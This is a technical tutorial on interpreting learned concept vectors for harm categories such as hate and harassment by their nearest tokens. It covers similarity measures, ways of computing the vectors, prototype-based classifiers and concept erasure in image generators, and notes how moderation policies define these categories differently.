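# Interpreting Learned Concept Representations by Their Nearest Tokens

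## Prototype vectors, tokens and nearness

A neural network represents a word, a picture or an idea such as "hate" as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is often several hundred entries long. Researchers can train a network so that one vector, or a handful, stands for a concept they care about. People can't tell what a vector means by reading its numbers, so researchers commonly list the few tokens (items in the model's vocabulary) whose vectors are closest to the learned one, and name it based on that list. If the closest tokens are "riot", "riots" and "burn", the vector gets a name like "civil disorder".

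Such names can help people who run content filters anticipate what a filter built on the vector will catch or miss. But each name is a guess based on a list of words near the vector, and both the list and its interpretation can be wrong.

### Tokens, embeddings and two measures of nearness

Text models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model treats as single units. Common words are usually one token, and rarer words are split into several. The vocabulary of CLIP, a model that handles both images and text, contains "graffiti", "graf" and "graff" as separate tokens.

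Each token has an embedding, the vector by which the model represents it. The information in an embedding lies in its position relative to other embeddings, and nobody assigned meanings to its individual numbers. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. Models also compute embeddings for whole sentences and images.

"Similar" needs a measure, and two are in common use. Take a learned vector p = (3, 4) and two tokens with embeddings a = (4, 3) and b = (10, 0). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For p and a it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and for p and b it is 3×10 + 4×0 = 30, so b comes out nearer. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

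$$\cos(p, a) = \frac{p \cdot a}{\|p\|\,\|a\|}$$

The lengths are 5 for p, 5 for a and 10 for b. The cosine similarity with p is therefore 24/25 = 0.96 for a and 30/50 = 0.6 for b, so a is nearer by this measure. The token b had the larger dot product only because its vector is longer, even though its direction differs more from that of p. Cosine similarity ignores length and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to -1 (opposite directions).

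So "the nearest tokens" is an incomplete description without the measure and the reference set (the collection of vectors searched). The appropriate measure depends on how the model uses its vectors.

### What a prototype does

A prototype vector, or prototype, is a vector that stands for a concept or part of one and that a system compares with its inputs. The prototypes a system uses together form its prototype bank. The simplest rule for using a bank is to compute the input's embedding, find the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to it, and act only if that similarity reaches a threshold.

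Suppose the bank holds the prototypes (3, 4) and (-4, 3), and the threshold is 0.9. An input at (4, 3) scores 0.96 against the first prototype and -0.28 against the second, so the system matches it to the first. An input at (10, 0) scores 0.6 and -0.8. The first prototype is again closer, but 0.6 is below the threshold, so the system doesn't match the input to either prototype.

*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule inside an image generator. If the prompt is close enough to a prototype of, say, violence, the generator steers the picture away from that prototype. Otherwise, it draws the picture as usual. A text filter could make the same comparison and flag the text instead. Some systems keep more than one match. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that scores its internal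 state against every prototype, sets negative similarities to zero and keeps a small number of the highest, which together shape the next word.

A concept may need several prototypes because its examples can look quite different. Violence in a picture, for instance, can mean bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot. If two of these varieties lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a single prototype halfway between them points along (1, 1) and has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so a threshold of 0.9 misses both. Worse, any input along (1, 1) scores 1, even if it has nothing to do with violence. Using a separate prototype for each variety avoids both problems.

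Cai and colleagues varied the number of prototypes from 1 to 128 for the concepts "sexual" and "shocking", and counted how often an automatic detector still flagged the generator's pictures. Flags became rarer as the number rose to 16, but the pictures matched their prompts somewhat less well. With still more prototypes, the match largely recovered and flags stayed rare. They settled on 16 for each category of harm, 2 for a cartoon character such as Snoopy and 1 for a painter's style. This is decent evidence that several vectors cover a broad concept better than one does, but the test measured only what the whole set removed, so it does not show that each of the 16 corresponds to something a person would have a word for.

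### Where the practice comes from

Interpreting a vector by its nearest neighbours is older than prototype banks. When word embeddings became popular after the release of word2vec in 2013, listing a word's nearest neighbours was the standard way to show that training had worked. For example, a query for one country returned other countries.

Analysts have interpreted topic models this way for even longer. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes, each of which is a set of probabilities over the vocabulary. Analysts print the ten or so most probable words and give them a title, such as "genetics" for "gene", "dna" and "genetic". Those words are part of the topic itself, whereas a prototype is a vector and its nearest tokens are other objects in the same space. Even the nearest tokens may be far from the prototype. In the lists that Cai and colleagues published, no token has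 a cosine similarity above 0.23 with its prototype.

*Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers* (Wang, 2018) is an early example of studying such classifiers through word lists. Wang put every word from a collection of tweets at the end of the sentence "they call you ..." and kept the words that made the classifier label the sentence as hate. After filtering, 101 words remained, which Wang sorted by hand into nine groups. Some groups contained slurs, while others contained pop-culture names and harmless dialect spellings such as "boutta" (about to), which Wang took as a sign that the classifier was biased against certain ways of writing. Wang scored words by the classifier's output rather than by distances between vectors, but people now also sort nearest tokens into named groups by hand.

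Prototypes came from image recognition. Ley and colleagues trace their design to Li and colleagues (2018) and Chen and colleagues (2019), whose networks explain a classification in the form "this looks like that", where "that" is an example learned in training. Image models of this type often move each prototype onto its nearest training example, which gives people an example to look at. Ley and colleagues dropped that step for language because each point in a text has one recorded next word but many possible ones, so they treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster. Since the prototype then no longer coincides with any example, they interpret it using the tokens it makes more likely and the passages that activate it most strongly.

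Learned prompts raised the same difficulty. An engineer can train vectors to use in place of word embeddings, instead of writing an instruction in words. These vectors work as a prompt but can't be read as text, so researchers began listing the nearest real tokens to see what training had found. The prototypes that Cai and colleagues use to steer their generator are learned prompts of this kind.

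### "Hate" and "harassment" are policy categories

Suppose the nearest tokens of a prototype all concern contempt for gay people. Is "hate" the right name for it?

By the definition in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), yes. Hate there means content that expresses, incites or promotes hate on the basis of a listed trait, and sexual orientation is on the list. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, would have to answer no. They built a moderation filter for the Singapore government and took their eight protected traits from the country's constitution and its fair-employment guidelines. Sexuality is not one of the eight, and their labelling instructions file derogatory language about it under "insults". Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy has a third list. All three cover race, religion, gender and disability, and they part ways after that:

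| Trait | OpenAI | Tan and colleagues | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | yes | no | yes |
| Caste | yes | not by name, but "descent" is listed | yes |
| Age | no | yes | only together with another listed trait |
| Marital status | no | yes | no |
| Serious disease | no | no | yes |

Research datasets can define hate speech even more loosely. Wang used tweets from Davidson and colleagues (2017), who count as hate speech any language "used to express hatred towards a targeted group", or meant to humiliate or insult its members. Their definition doesn't limit targeted groups to those with listed traits. OpenAI classifies hateful content about groups outside its hate category, such as chess players, as harassment. Under the tweet dataset's wording, the same content would count as hate speech.

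Definitions also change. An earlier version of Meta's rules prohibited saying "I hate" or "I despise" about a protected group. The current list of prohibited expressions omits both phrases, although its introduction still mentions contempt. This change matters when interpreting a prototype whose nearest tokens are "hate", "hates" and "hated".

Harassment is harder to define. OpenAI describes it as content that expresses, incites or promotes "harassing language towards any target", which is nearly circular but applies equally to every target. Under Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy, what counts depends mostly on who the target is. Minors get the most protection, private adults less, and public figures the least. A post calling a private person incompetent can break the rules if that person reports it, while the same post about a government minister generally stays up. Repeated unwanted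 contact also counts. A filter that compares one text with a prototype has no information about the target's fame, complaints or earlier messages, so no prototype used this way could capture harassment as Meta defines it, even if its nearest tokens are clearly about harassment.

Even a single company can define hate speech inconsistently. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for its cloud customers, defines it as negative or harmful comments "targeting identity and/or protected attributes". An older Google guide to the Gemini models used the same wording to define harassment, and described hate speech as "rude, disrespectful, or profane". Perhaps this was only a mix-up in a table. The newer version, *Safety settings*, defines hate speech by the target's attributes and harassment by abuse, threats and the intent to bully, torment or ridicule.

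Many datasets give labellers little guidance. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 23 report no definition, 71 adopt an earlier one and 41 state their own. The same label can therefore mean different things in different datasets, as *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) points out. *xList-Hate* (2026) adds that classifiers often learn shortcuts specific to their training dataset. A prototype learned from such data reflects what its labellers took the label to mean.

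For hate speech, the choice of definition may matter less in practice than the differences in wording suggest. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations under six definitions, ranging from short published ones to a detailed rulebook, and compared the results with one another and with human labels. Any two sets of hate speech labels disagreed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, the disagreement between definitions ranged from 209 to 587 per 1,000. Harassment fell in between, with trouble over political defamation and abuse inside role-play. The hate speech result is weaker than it looks because the conversations came from HarmBench, a safety test set with no hate speech category, so most were probably easy negatives on which any sensible definition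 would agree. Disputed cases, such as sexuality in Singapore or chess players anywhere, may rarely have come up.

The claim "this prototype means hate" is incomplete unless it specifies whose definition of hate is meant, because the label is right or wrong only relative to that definition.

### CLIP and the seven categories

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on a very large set of captioned images, so that an image and its own caption get a high cosine similarity and mismatched pairs get a low one. Images, sentences and single tokens therefore share one vector space, and it makes sense to look for the tokens nearest to a vector derived from images. Stable Diffusion v1.4, the image generator that Cai and colleagues worked with, uses CLIP's text network to process its prompts.

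Cai and colleagues took seven categories of harm from a test set of 4,703 prompts that *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The test set's creators collected the prompts behind the top 250 images returned by Lexica, an image search site that finds images by their similarity to the query in CLIP's space. A prompt may therefore be in a category partly because CLIP placed its image near a search term. Cai and colleagues wrote new prompts for learning their prototypes but did not add definitions of the seven categories.

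The running example from here on is the bank of 112 prototypes learned in CLIP's space for these categories, 16 for each.

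## Learning the vectors that stand for a concept

A vector for "hate" could be the average embedding of many hateful posts, the centre of one cluster of those embeddings, or the weights a classifier uses to separate hateful posts from others. These vectors can point in quite different directions even when they come from the same data. A token close to one may be far from the others, so anyone naming a vector from its nearest tokens needs to know how it was computed.

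### Averages and differences

The simplest method is to collect examples of a concept, compute their embeddings and take the average. *MD-ProTector* (2026) gives prototypical networks, which Snell and colleagues published in 2017, as the standard example. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, did this for hate speech. They ran labelled posts through a language model and computed one average for the hateful posts and one for the rest:

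$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} h(x)$$

Here D_c is the set of posts with label c, and h(x) is the model's vector for post x. A new post gets the label whose average vector has the higher cosine similarity with the post's own vector.

Averaging the embeddings of hateful tweets cancels much of what is peculiar to individual tweets and keeps what they share, which includes a good deal besides hate. Suppose the first number of an embedding reflects being a tweet and the second reflects hate. Two hateful tweets lie at (5, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones at (5, -1) and (5, -3). The averages are (5, 2) and (5, -2), and they classify all four tweets correctly. Yet a token from everyday Twitter talk, at (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the hateful average, while a token for hate itself, at (0, 1), has a similarity of only 0.37. The hateful prototype therefore works as a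 classifier even though its nearest tokens are about Twitter rather than hate.

Subtracting one average from the other removes the shared part. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes this "difference-in-means" vector:

$$v = \mu^{(+)} - \mu^{(-)}$$

In the example, v is (0, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with the hate token and 0 with the Twitter token. However, v contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples. If the hateful tweets are about politics and the harmless ones are about cooking, v also points from cooking to politics, and political words will be near it.

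How much to subtract is also a choice. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied a language model's internal states into another run. For each question, they averaged the states that led to a correct answer and, separately, the states that did not. The two averages were close together. Mehrafarin and Konstas then steered the model with the successful average minus a fraction of the failed one. On Llama 3.1 8B, mean accuracy over 25 tasks was 80% with nothing subtracted, 85% with a fraction of 0.5 and 83% with 0.75. The direction that steered best therefore still contained part of what the two averages had in common, and its nearest tokens would probably show some of that too.

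### The weights of a linear classifier

A linear classifier learns a weight vector w and a number b. In logistic regression, the most common kind, they give the probability that an input x contains the concept:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes and points to the concept's side, and many researchers take it as the concept's vector. The toxicity probe used in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of GPT-2, is a classifier of this kind. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a decent argument for using w, which is that training uses every example to find the best separation, while the classes may not separate best along the line between their averages.

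However, weights that separate two classes well can have misleading nearest tokens. Suppose hate adds 1 to the first number of a post's embedding and nothing to the second, while shouting adds equally to both and is just as common in harmless posts as in hateful ones. Harmless posts lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and hateful ones at (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The first number alone can't separate them, because (1, 1) is harmless and (1, 0) is hateful. The first number minus the second can, because it is 0 for every harmless post and 1 for every hateful one. A classifier therefore learns weights along (1, -1). A token at (1, 0), the direction that hate adds, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with those weights, but so does a token at (0, -1), which is at right angles to that direction. The second token is among the nearest only because the classifier uses the second number to subtract the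 shouting. The difference of means is (2, 1) - (1, 1) = (1, 0), which is the direction that hate adds.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call features like the shouting "distractors" and measured their effect in image classifiers. They needed cases where the true direction was known, so they planted concepts themselves, for instance by printing timestamps on photographs of skin lesions or brightening X-rays of hands. Comparing the same image with and without the planted concept gave the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, and on all three datasets, their alternative vector aligned with the true direction better than a classifier's weights did, although the weights separated the classes better. They compute the alternative from how each number in the embedding varies with the label:

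$$h \propto \sum_{x} \left(a(x) - \bar{a}\right)\left(t - \bar{t}\right)$$

Here a(x) is the embedding, t is the label, and bars mark averages. With two labels, this reduces to the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas found the same divergence in their classifiers for two language models, so they built their directions from averages.

A high score doesn't show that a classifier's weights have the right direction either. All 148 concepts in *Probing the Probes* (2025) were perfectly separable on the training examples, because each embedding had far more dimensions than there were examples. In that situation, a separating boundary exists for almost any labelling, including a random one.

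The difference of means therefore looks like the safer choice for naming a vector. But if shouting were more common in the hateful posts than in the others, subtracting the means would no longer cancel it out, and words for shouting would appear among the nearest tokens.

### Centroids of clusters

All these methods give a concept a single vector. To get several, researchers can sort the examples into clusters and average each cluster separately. The usual algorithm, k-means, looks for K centres (centroids) that minimise the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre:

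$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_K} \sum_i \min_k \|x_i - p_k\|^2$$

K-means clustering starts with K provisional centres, assigns every example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until little changes.

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) clusters sentence embeddings in this way and uses the centroids as prototypes in a small model that imitates a large model's classifications. It explains each prototype by its nearest training sentence. In its hotel-review example, the prototypes stand for cleanliness, service and breakfast.

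The centroid of a tight cluster lies close to its members, so its nearest tokens should describe them well, but the centroid of a loose cluster may resemble none of its members. K-means also returns K clusters whether or not the data contain K groups, and it groups by whatever varies most. It might group hateful posts by target, but it might just as easily group them by length or source website.

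### Prototypes trained inside a classifier

Averages and centroids summarise existing data. A classifier can instead learn prototype vectors during training, along with its other parameters. It computes an input's similarity to each prototype, s₁ to s_K, and predicts the label from those similarities alone. Training moves the prototypes wherever they reduce errors. Because a vector can reduce errors without resembling any example, designers usually add further training goals.

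Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, give each class an equal number of prototypes and minimise a weighted sum:

$$L = \lambda_0 L_{\text{error}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{cohesion}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{separation}}$$

The cohesion term pulls a text and the prototypes of its own class together, and the separation term pushes the text away from the closest prototypes of other classes. On film reviews, accuracy peaked when the error term had a weight of 0.3. Raising the weight further made the prototypes less representative and the predictions worse, while a weight of 0 gave prototypes that did not help with the task. Up to a point, then, the designers could make the prototypes resemble the data without losing accuracy.

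After training, each prototype receives the text of the nearest training example from its own class. This restriction can hide the fact that a text from another class is nearer. Several prototypes can also receive the same text. With 1,000 prototypes, duplicates were rarest when the cohesion and separation terms acted on one prototype per text. They became much more common as the terms acted on more prototypes per text, while accuracy improved slightly. A large set of prototypes may therefore represent far fewer distinct meanings than its size suggests.

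*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) compares prototypes with stretches of text instead of whole reviews, since one review can praise the acting and complain about the plot. For each prototype, the model finds the most relevant stretch and computes its cosine similarity to the prototype. A logistic regression then takes all the similarities as input and gives each prototype a positive or negative weight. In one model of film reviews, a prototype for "highly entertaining flick" has a weight of 0.985 towards a positive verdict, and one for poor special effects has a weight of -0.956. In a hate speech filter built this way, a prototype could lower the predicted probability of hate speech, and a reader could not tell this from its nearest tokens alone.

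*ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to texts with several labels at once, such as a hotel review about both the food and the price. It splits sentences at commas and semicolons. Training alternates between 10 rounds that adjust the prototypes with the classifier fixed and 100 rounds that adjust the classifier with the prototypes fixed. Scores on the paper's hotel reviews fell without this alternation. The method explains a prototype by its nearest pieces of training text, which a language model condenses into a short summary.

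In one of their errors, the model classified the affectionate tweet "i love ur angry comments" as anger because of the word "angry". "Anger" may be a fair name for what such a prototype matches, but it is a poor guide to what the matching tweets mean.

### How Cai and colleagues built their bank

Cai and colleagues combine several of these ideas to build a bank of 112 prototypes for CLIP. They cluster differences, then train a prompt to match each centroid.

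They avoided the cooking-and-politics problem by producing matched examples. For each category, they generated 400 prompts from templates and paired each one with a counterpart that left out the concept but kept the rest. In one prompt for the "sexual" category, "artistic nude silhouette" became "casual clothing", while the couple, dressing room, light and camera angle stayed the same. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate four pictures for each prompt and four for its counterpart, with the same random seeds for both sets so that matching pictures would differ in little except the concept.

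CLIP's image network turned each picture into a vector. Cai and colleagues subtracted every counterpart vector from every vector for the original prompt:

$$Z = \{\, z_{i,j} - z^-_{i,k} \mid 1 \le i \le 400,\; 1 \le j, k \le 4 \,\}$$

Here z with subscripts i and j is the j-th picture for prompt i, and the minus sign marks pictures without the concept. Each pair of prompts yields 4 × 4 = 16 differences, for a total of 6,400 per category. Only 4 of the 16 compare pictures from the same seed, so the other 12 also include chance differences in composition. Averaging should cancel most of these chance differences.

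K-means then sorted the 6,400 differences into 16 clusters, and the centroids became the image prototypes. With only one cluster, the centroid would be the difference of means, so the procedure splits one concept direction into 16. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar work on language models, which clusters such differences and then trains one linear classifier per cluster to find several aspects of a concept.

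A centroid of this kind is an average of differences, not the embedding of any picture or text. Suppose a picture of a street with a riot lies at (5, 4) and the same street without the riot at (5, 1). The difference is (0, 3), which is far from every picture of a street because they all have 5 as their first coordinate. The vector represents a change from one picture to another, so it also depends on what replaced the concept. For example, a centroid built from nude figures and their clothed counterparts points towards nudity and away from casual clothing.

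The centroid is also computed from image embeddings, not text embeddings. Although CLIP's training brings matching images and captions together, *Mining Fine-Grained Image-Text Alignment for Zero-Shot Captioning via Text-Only Training* (2024) describes a "modality gap" in which image and text embeddings occupy distinct regions of the space. Subtracting one image embedding from another cancels what all image embeddings share, but the result still lacks what all text embeddings share. Even a token that describes the change well may therefore have a low cosine similarity with the centroid.

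Stable Diffusion takes prompts, so it can't use a centroid directly. For each one, Cai and colleagues trained a prompt made of L adjustable vectors. They started from random numbers, ran the prompt through CLIP's text network, and took the output at the marker that ends a text as a summary of the whole. Over 2,000 steps they adjusted the prompt to bring that summary closer in direction to the centroid, while the text network itself stayed fixed:

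$$\max_{p_T} \; \cos\left(p_I,\, E(p_T)\right)$$

Here p_I is the centroid, p_T is the learned prompt and E(p_T) is the prompt's summary. "Prototype" can mean any of these. The centroid is used only as a training target, and the learned prompt is used for steering. The system compares the summary with a user's prompt to find the closest prototype above the threshold.

An image generator of this type begins with noise and repeatedly predicts which noise to remove. Let ε(z) be its prediction for the unfinished picture z without any prompt, ε(z, c) its prediction with the user's prompt c, and ε(z, p_T) its prediction with the learned prompt. The adjusted prediction is:

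$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon(z) + \alpha\left[\varepsilon(z, c) - \varepsilon(z)\right] - \beta\left[\varepsilon(z, p_T) - \varepsilon(z)\right]$$

The term with α pushes the picture towards what the user asked for, and the term with β pushes it away from the prototype. To cover the seven categories together, Cai and colleagues pooled all the prototypes in one bank, because one prompt can involve several kinds of harm. A prompt from the "hate" category may match a prototype learned for violence.

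### Choosing the number of prototypes

When Cai and colleagues tested 1 to 128 prototypes, they used flags from NudeNet, a nudity detector, for "sexual" and from Q16, a general detector of inappropriate images, for "shocking". In their results, 32 prototypes looks at least as good as 16, the number they describe as the best compromise. The match between pictures and prompts, measured by CLIP similarity, was near its lowest point at 16. At 32 and above, it had largely recovered and flags were still rare.

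The dip is hard to interpret because the test prompts for "sexual" came from that category, and a picture without nudity can't fully match a prompt that asks for it. Some of the dip probably comes from removing the nudity successfully. The later recovery might mean that narrower prototypes remove the nudity and leave more of the rest of the picture intact, but the test can't confirm that.

Cai and colleagues used 16 for hate and harassment as well, without a similar test for either.

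The best number of prototypes varies in other systems too. Wei and Zhu got their best accuracy with 20 prototypes for hotel reviews, 40 for film reviews, and 50 for Amazon and Yelp reviews. Xie and colleagues saw gains from adding prototypes until they had about 1,000, close to the 1,024 dimensions of their embeddings. In the hotel data of Nareti and colleagues, adding prototypes helped at first, but further ones were redundant.

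All of these researchers chose K by how well the system performed its task, but a bank of vectors that people can name might need a different K. Ley and colleagues offer a hint of this in a small model trained on simple children's stories. With 1,024 prototypes, the one that contributed most to the word "dragon" in one story favoured "story", "bird", "and" and "new". With 4,096, the top contributor favoured "prince", "knight", "queen" and "dragon". The model's overall prediction error barely changed, so a test of prediction alone would have given no reason to prefer the bank that is easier to name.

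### Keeping prototypes close to real data

Every vector has nearest tokens, even one that lies far from anything the model has ever computed. Suppose the four tokens closest to such a vector score 0.06, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05. They rank above the other tokens by tiny margins and may have nothing in common, and a slightly different vector would have different nearest tokens. Examples don't help either, since no sentence or picture lies near enough to show what the vector matches. A person can still name the list, but has little evidence for the name.

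Several training methods try to prevent this. Wei and Zhu first cluster the training sentences and keep the 50 closest to each cluster centre as candidates. During training, each prototype p moves towards c, the average of its three nearest candidates:

$$p' = \omega\,(p + \tau u) + (1 - \omega)\,c, \qquad \omega = \text{sigmoid}\left(\gamma\,(d - \tau)\right)$$

Here d is the distance from p to c, u is a vector of length 1 pointing from p to c, and γ sets how gradual the switch is. If the prototype is much farther away than τ, ω is close to 1 and the prototype moves a distance τ towards c. If it is much nearer, ω is close to 0 and it lands almost on c. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points on five datasets, so the alignment helps classification. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the alignment also makes prototypes easier to understand.

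Nareti and colleagues use two closeness terms to learn prototypes. One draws the nearest prototype closer to each piece of text, and the other requires each prototype to have at least one piece of text nearby. Another term keeps prototypes from pointing the same way. A search for good classification scores produced a weight of 0.01 for the closeness terms and 0.98 for the terms that keep prototypes selective and different from one another. These weights don't show how much influence each term has, because the terms differ in size. A search for nameable prototypes might have produced different weights.

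Ley and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that closeness to data matters for naming. Their language model, PRISM, rebuilds its last internal state z from a few active prototypes and a remainder r:

$$z = \sum_i a_i p_i + r, \qquad Wz = \sum_i a_i (W p_i) + Wr$$

The activation a_i is the cosine similarity between z and prototype p_i, and W is the matrix that turns an internal state into a score for every token. Each prototype therefore adds its own fixed list of token scores, Wp_i, to the prediction. Two of the training goals reward accurate prediction and a small remainder. On their own, these goals can produce useful vectors that lie far from any state the model actually reaches, so Ley and colleagues added two clustering goals. Written as quantities that training tries to raise, they are:

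$$R_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \max_t a_{t,i}, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max_i a_{t,i}$$

Here t runs over the T positions in a batch of text. R₁ pulls every prototype towards its nearest real state, and R₂ pulls every real state towards its nearest prototype. The bank's coverage is R₁ measured over a long stream of text. A value near 1 means nearly every prototype has a real state pointing the same way. Coverage was about 0.94 to 1.00 in the larger models, which had up to 1.6 billion parameters.

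In the children's story model, adding the clustering goals raised coverage from 0.179 to 0.987, while prediction error rose only from 1.2435 to 1.2513. A sentence about a birthday cake shows the effect on naming. Without clustering, the top words for the prototype that contributed most to the word "cake" included "tiger", "gorilla", "child", "cat" and "dancer". With clustering, the top words for the largest contributor included "cake", "pastry", "cakes" and "batter". Ley and colleagues picked that example, but clustering also improved the correct next word's average rank in the active prototypes' lists, from about 62 to about 15.

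High coverage doesn't guarantee a clear meaning, though. The bank of 4,096 prototypes had lower coverage than the one with 1,024 (0.823 against 0.987), yet the correct word ranked higher in its lists, at about 8 instead of 15. Coverage measures only whether some real state lies near a prototype. That state could be unusual, and the states around it could have nothing else in common.

PRISM has no hard projection onto single training examples, so it relies on the clustering goals to keep its prototypes close to real text. How close prototypes stay also depends on when they are added. When Ley and colleagues added them to an already trained model, the best coverage they reached was 0.473. A prototype bank added to an existing language model will probably also be less close to the data.

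The centroids of Cai and colleagues can't pass this kind of test, because a difference between two pictures isn't supposed to lie near any picture. But each centroid is the centre of a cluster of pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without, so looking at the pairs nearest the centre would show directly what change the centroid represents.

| Method | What is learned | What can be read from it |
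|---|---|---|
| Class average (Proskurina and colleagues) | One mean embedding per label | What the examples share, including topic, style and source |
| Difference of means | One direction from examples without the concept to examples with it | Everything that distinguishes the two sets |
| Weights of a linear classifier | One direction that separates the classes | What helps separation, including corrections for unrelated features |
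| Cluster centroids (Wei and colleagues) | K averages of similar sentences | The nearest training sentence, if the cluster is tight |
| Proto-lm (Xie and colleagues) | Prototypes for each class, trained with the classifier | The nearest training text of the same class |
| ProtoLens (Wei and Zhu) | Prototypes that training moves towards real sentences | Nearby sentences, and a weight for or against a label |
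| ProtoSiTex (Nareti and colleagues) | Prototypes for parts of sentences, shared by several labels | A summary of the nearest pieces of text |
| PRISM (Ley and colleagues) | Prototypes inside a language model, close to its real states | The tokens each prototype favours, and the passages that activate it |
| Prototype-guided erasure (Cai and colleagues) | 16 average differences between pictures per category, and a prompt fitted to each | The change a concept makes to a picture, through nearby tokens or the picture pairs in the cluster |

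## Finding the nearest tokens

To see what their prototypes stood for, Cai and colleagues passed each token in CLIP's vocabulary separately through CLIP's text network and listed the tokens whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity with each prototype. The list for one "illegal activity" prototype included "graffiti" (0.23), "streetart" (0.18), "banksy" (0.18) and "mural" (0.17). Other researchers search different collections of vectors or measure similarity differently, which could produce a different list for the same prototype.

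The general procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the reference set. Each of its vectors comes with a token, a sentence or a picture that people can look at.
2. Choose the similarity measure, usually cosine similarity or the dot product.
3. Decide whether to centre or filter the vectors, which means removing a component that many of them share.
4. Score every entry in the reference set against the prototype.
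5. Keep the k entries with the highest scores, along with the scores themselves.
6. Record all these choices, including exactly which vector the scores belong to.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the scoring step as one formula that covers most versions in use:

$$s_j = f(p, r_j)$$

Here p is the vector to interpret, r_j is the j-th entry in the reference set, and f is the similarity measure.

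The scores should be recorded because they show when a list is probably meaningless. The list for one of the "sexual" prototypes is "natureuk", "receptor", "portrait" and "anesthesia", with scores of 0.06 to 0.07. Cai and colleagues treat this list as noise, but without the scores it would look as trustworthy as one whose top token is "lingerie", with a score of 0.23. The value of k should be recorded too, since a longer list is more likely to include a word that seems to fit.

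The running example shows why it's necessary to record which vector was scored. Cai and colleagues say they scored "the learned prototype", which could mean the centroid or the learned prompt's summary. Both lie in CLIP's shared space, so they could have scored either one. The low scores fit the centroid somewhat better, because it lacks the component that text embeddings have in common, though a prompt trained to imitate the centroid might also score low. If they used the centroids, the published lists describe vectors that the running system never compares with anyone's prompt.

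### Which vectors to search

A reference set is valid only if its vectors and the prototype are in the same space, so that a given direction means the same thing for both. Unrelated spaces often have the same number of dimensions, so the calculation can run without an error and return a list even when the reference set is invalid.

**Input embeddings.** The input embedding matrix holds each token's vector as it enters the model, before any context affects it. It suits vectors that enter the model at the same point, such as the adjustable vectors that make up a learned prompt. According to Krojer and colleagues, Lester and colleagues (2021) sometimes found interpretable neighbours for learned prompts, though only generic words loosely related to the task, and Bailey and colleagues (2023) disputed that such vectors behave like words at all. The text network combines all the vectors in a prompt,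 so the neighbours of a single vector may reveal little about what the whole prompt does.

**The unembedding matrix.** A language model ends by multiplying its last internal state by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector per token. The unembedding read-out, which many researchers call the logit lens, does the same with any other vector z. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give it as:

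$$P = \text{softmax}(z W_U)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. This read-out suits the prototypes in PRISM, the language model of Ley and colleagues, because the prototypes are parts of the last internal state.

However, the read-out gives the tokens that a vector makes more likely to come next, which may differ from what the vector represents. Krojer and colleagues gave models pictures of written words. When the word was "couch", the nearest neighbour among words in context at one position was also "couch", but the unembedding read-out gave "potato". Similarly, the read-out of a vector for a slur could list words that tend to follow the slur.

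**Single tokens through a text encoder.** CLIP prototypes lie in the text network's output space, so input embeddings are the wrong vectors to compare them with. Cai and colleagues instead sent each token through the whole network, which puts the tokens in the same space as the prototypes. But many tokens are only pieces of words, and the published lists contain "boudo", "thren", "kilom" and "assa". CLIP learned from captions, so a word piece on its own is an unusual input, and its vector may poorly represent the words that contain it. Whole words can also be ambiguous: "strip", which is in the list for one "sexual" prototype, can mean undressing or a narrow piece of land. The candidates don't have to come from the vocabulary, since anyone with the text network can embed complete words or phrases, such as "a burning flag".

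A model computes a different vector for "strip" in "a strip of land" than in "a strip club". Researchers can run many sentences through a model, store the vector of every token at several layers, and search these vectors for the ones nearest to a concept representation. Each neighbour then comes with a sentence that shows its sense.

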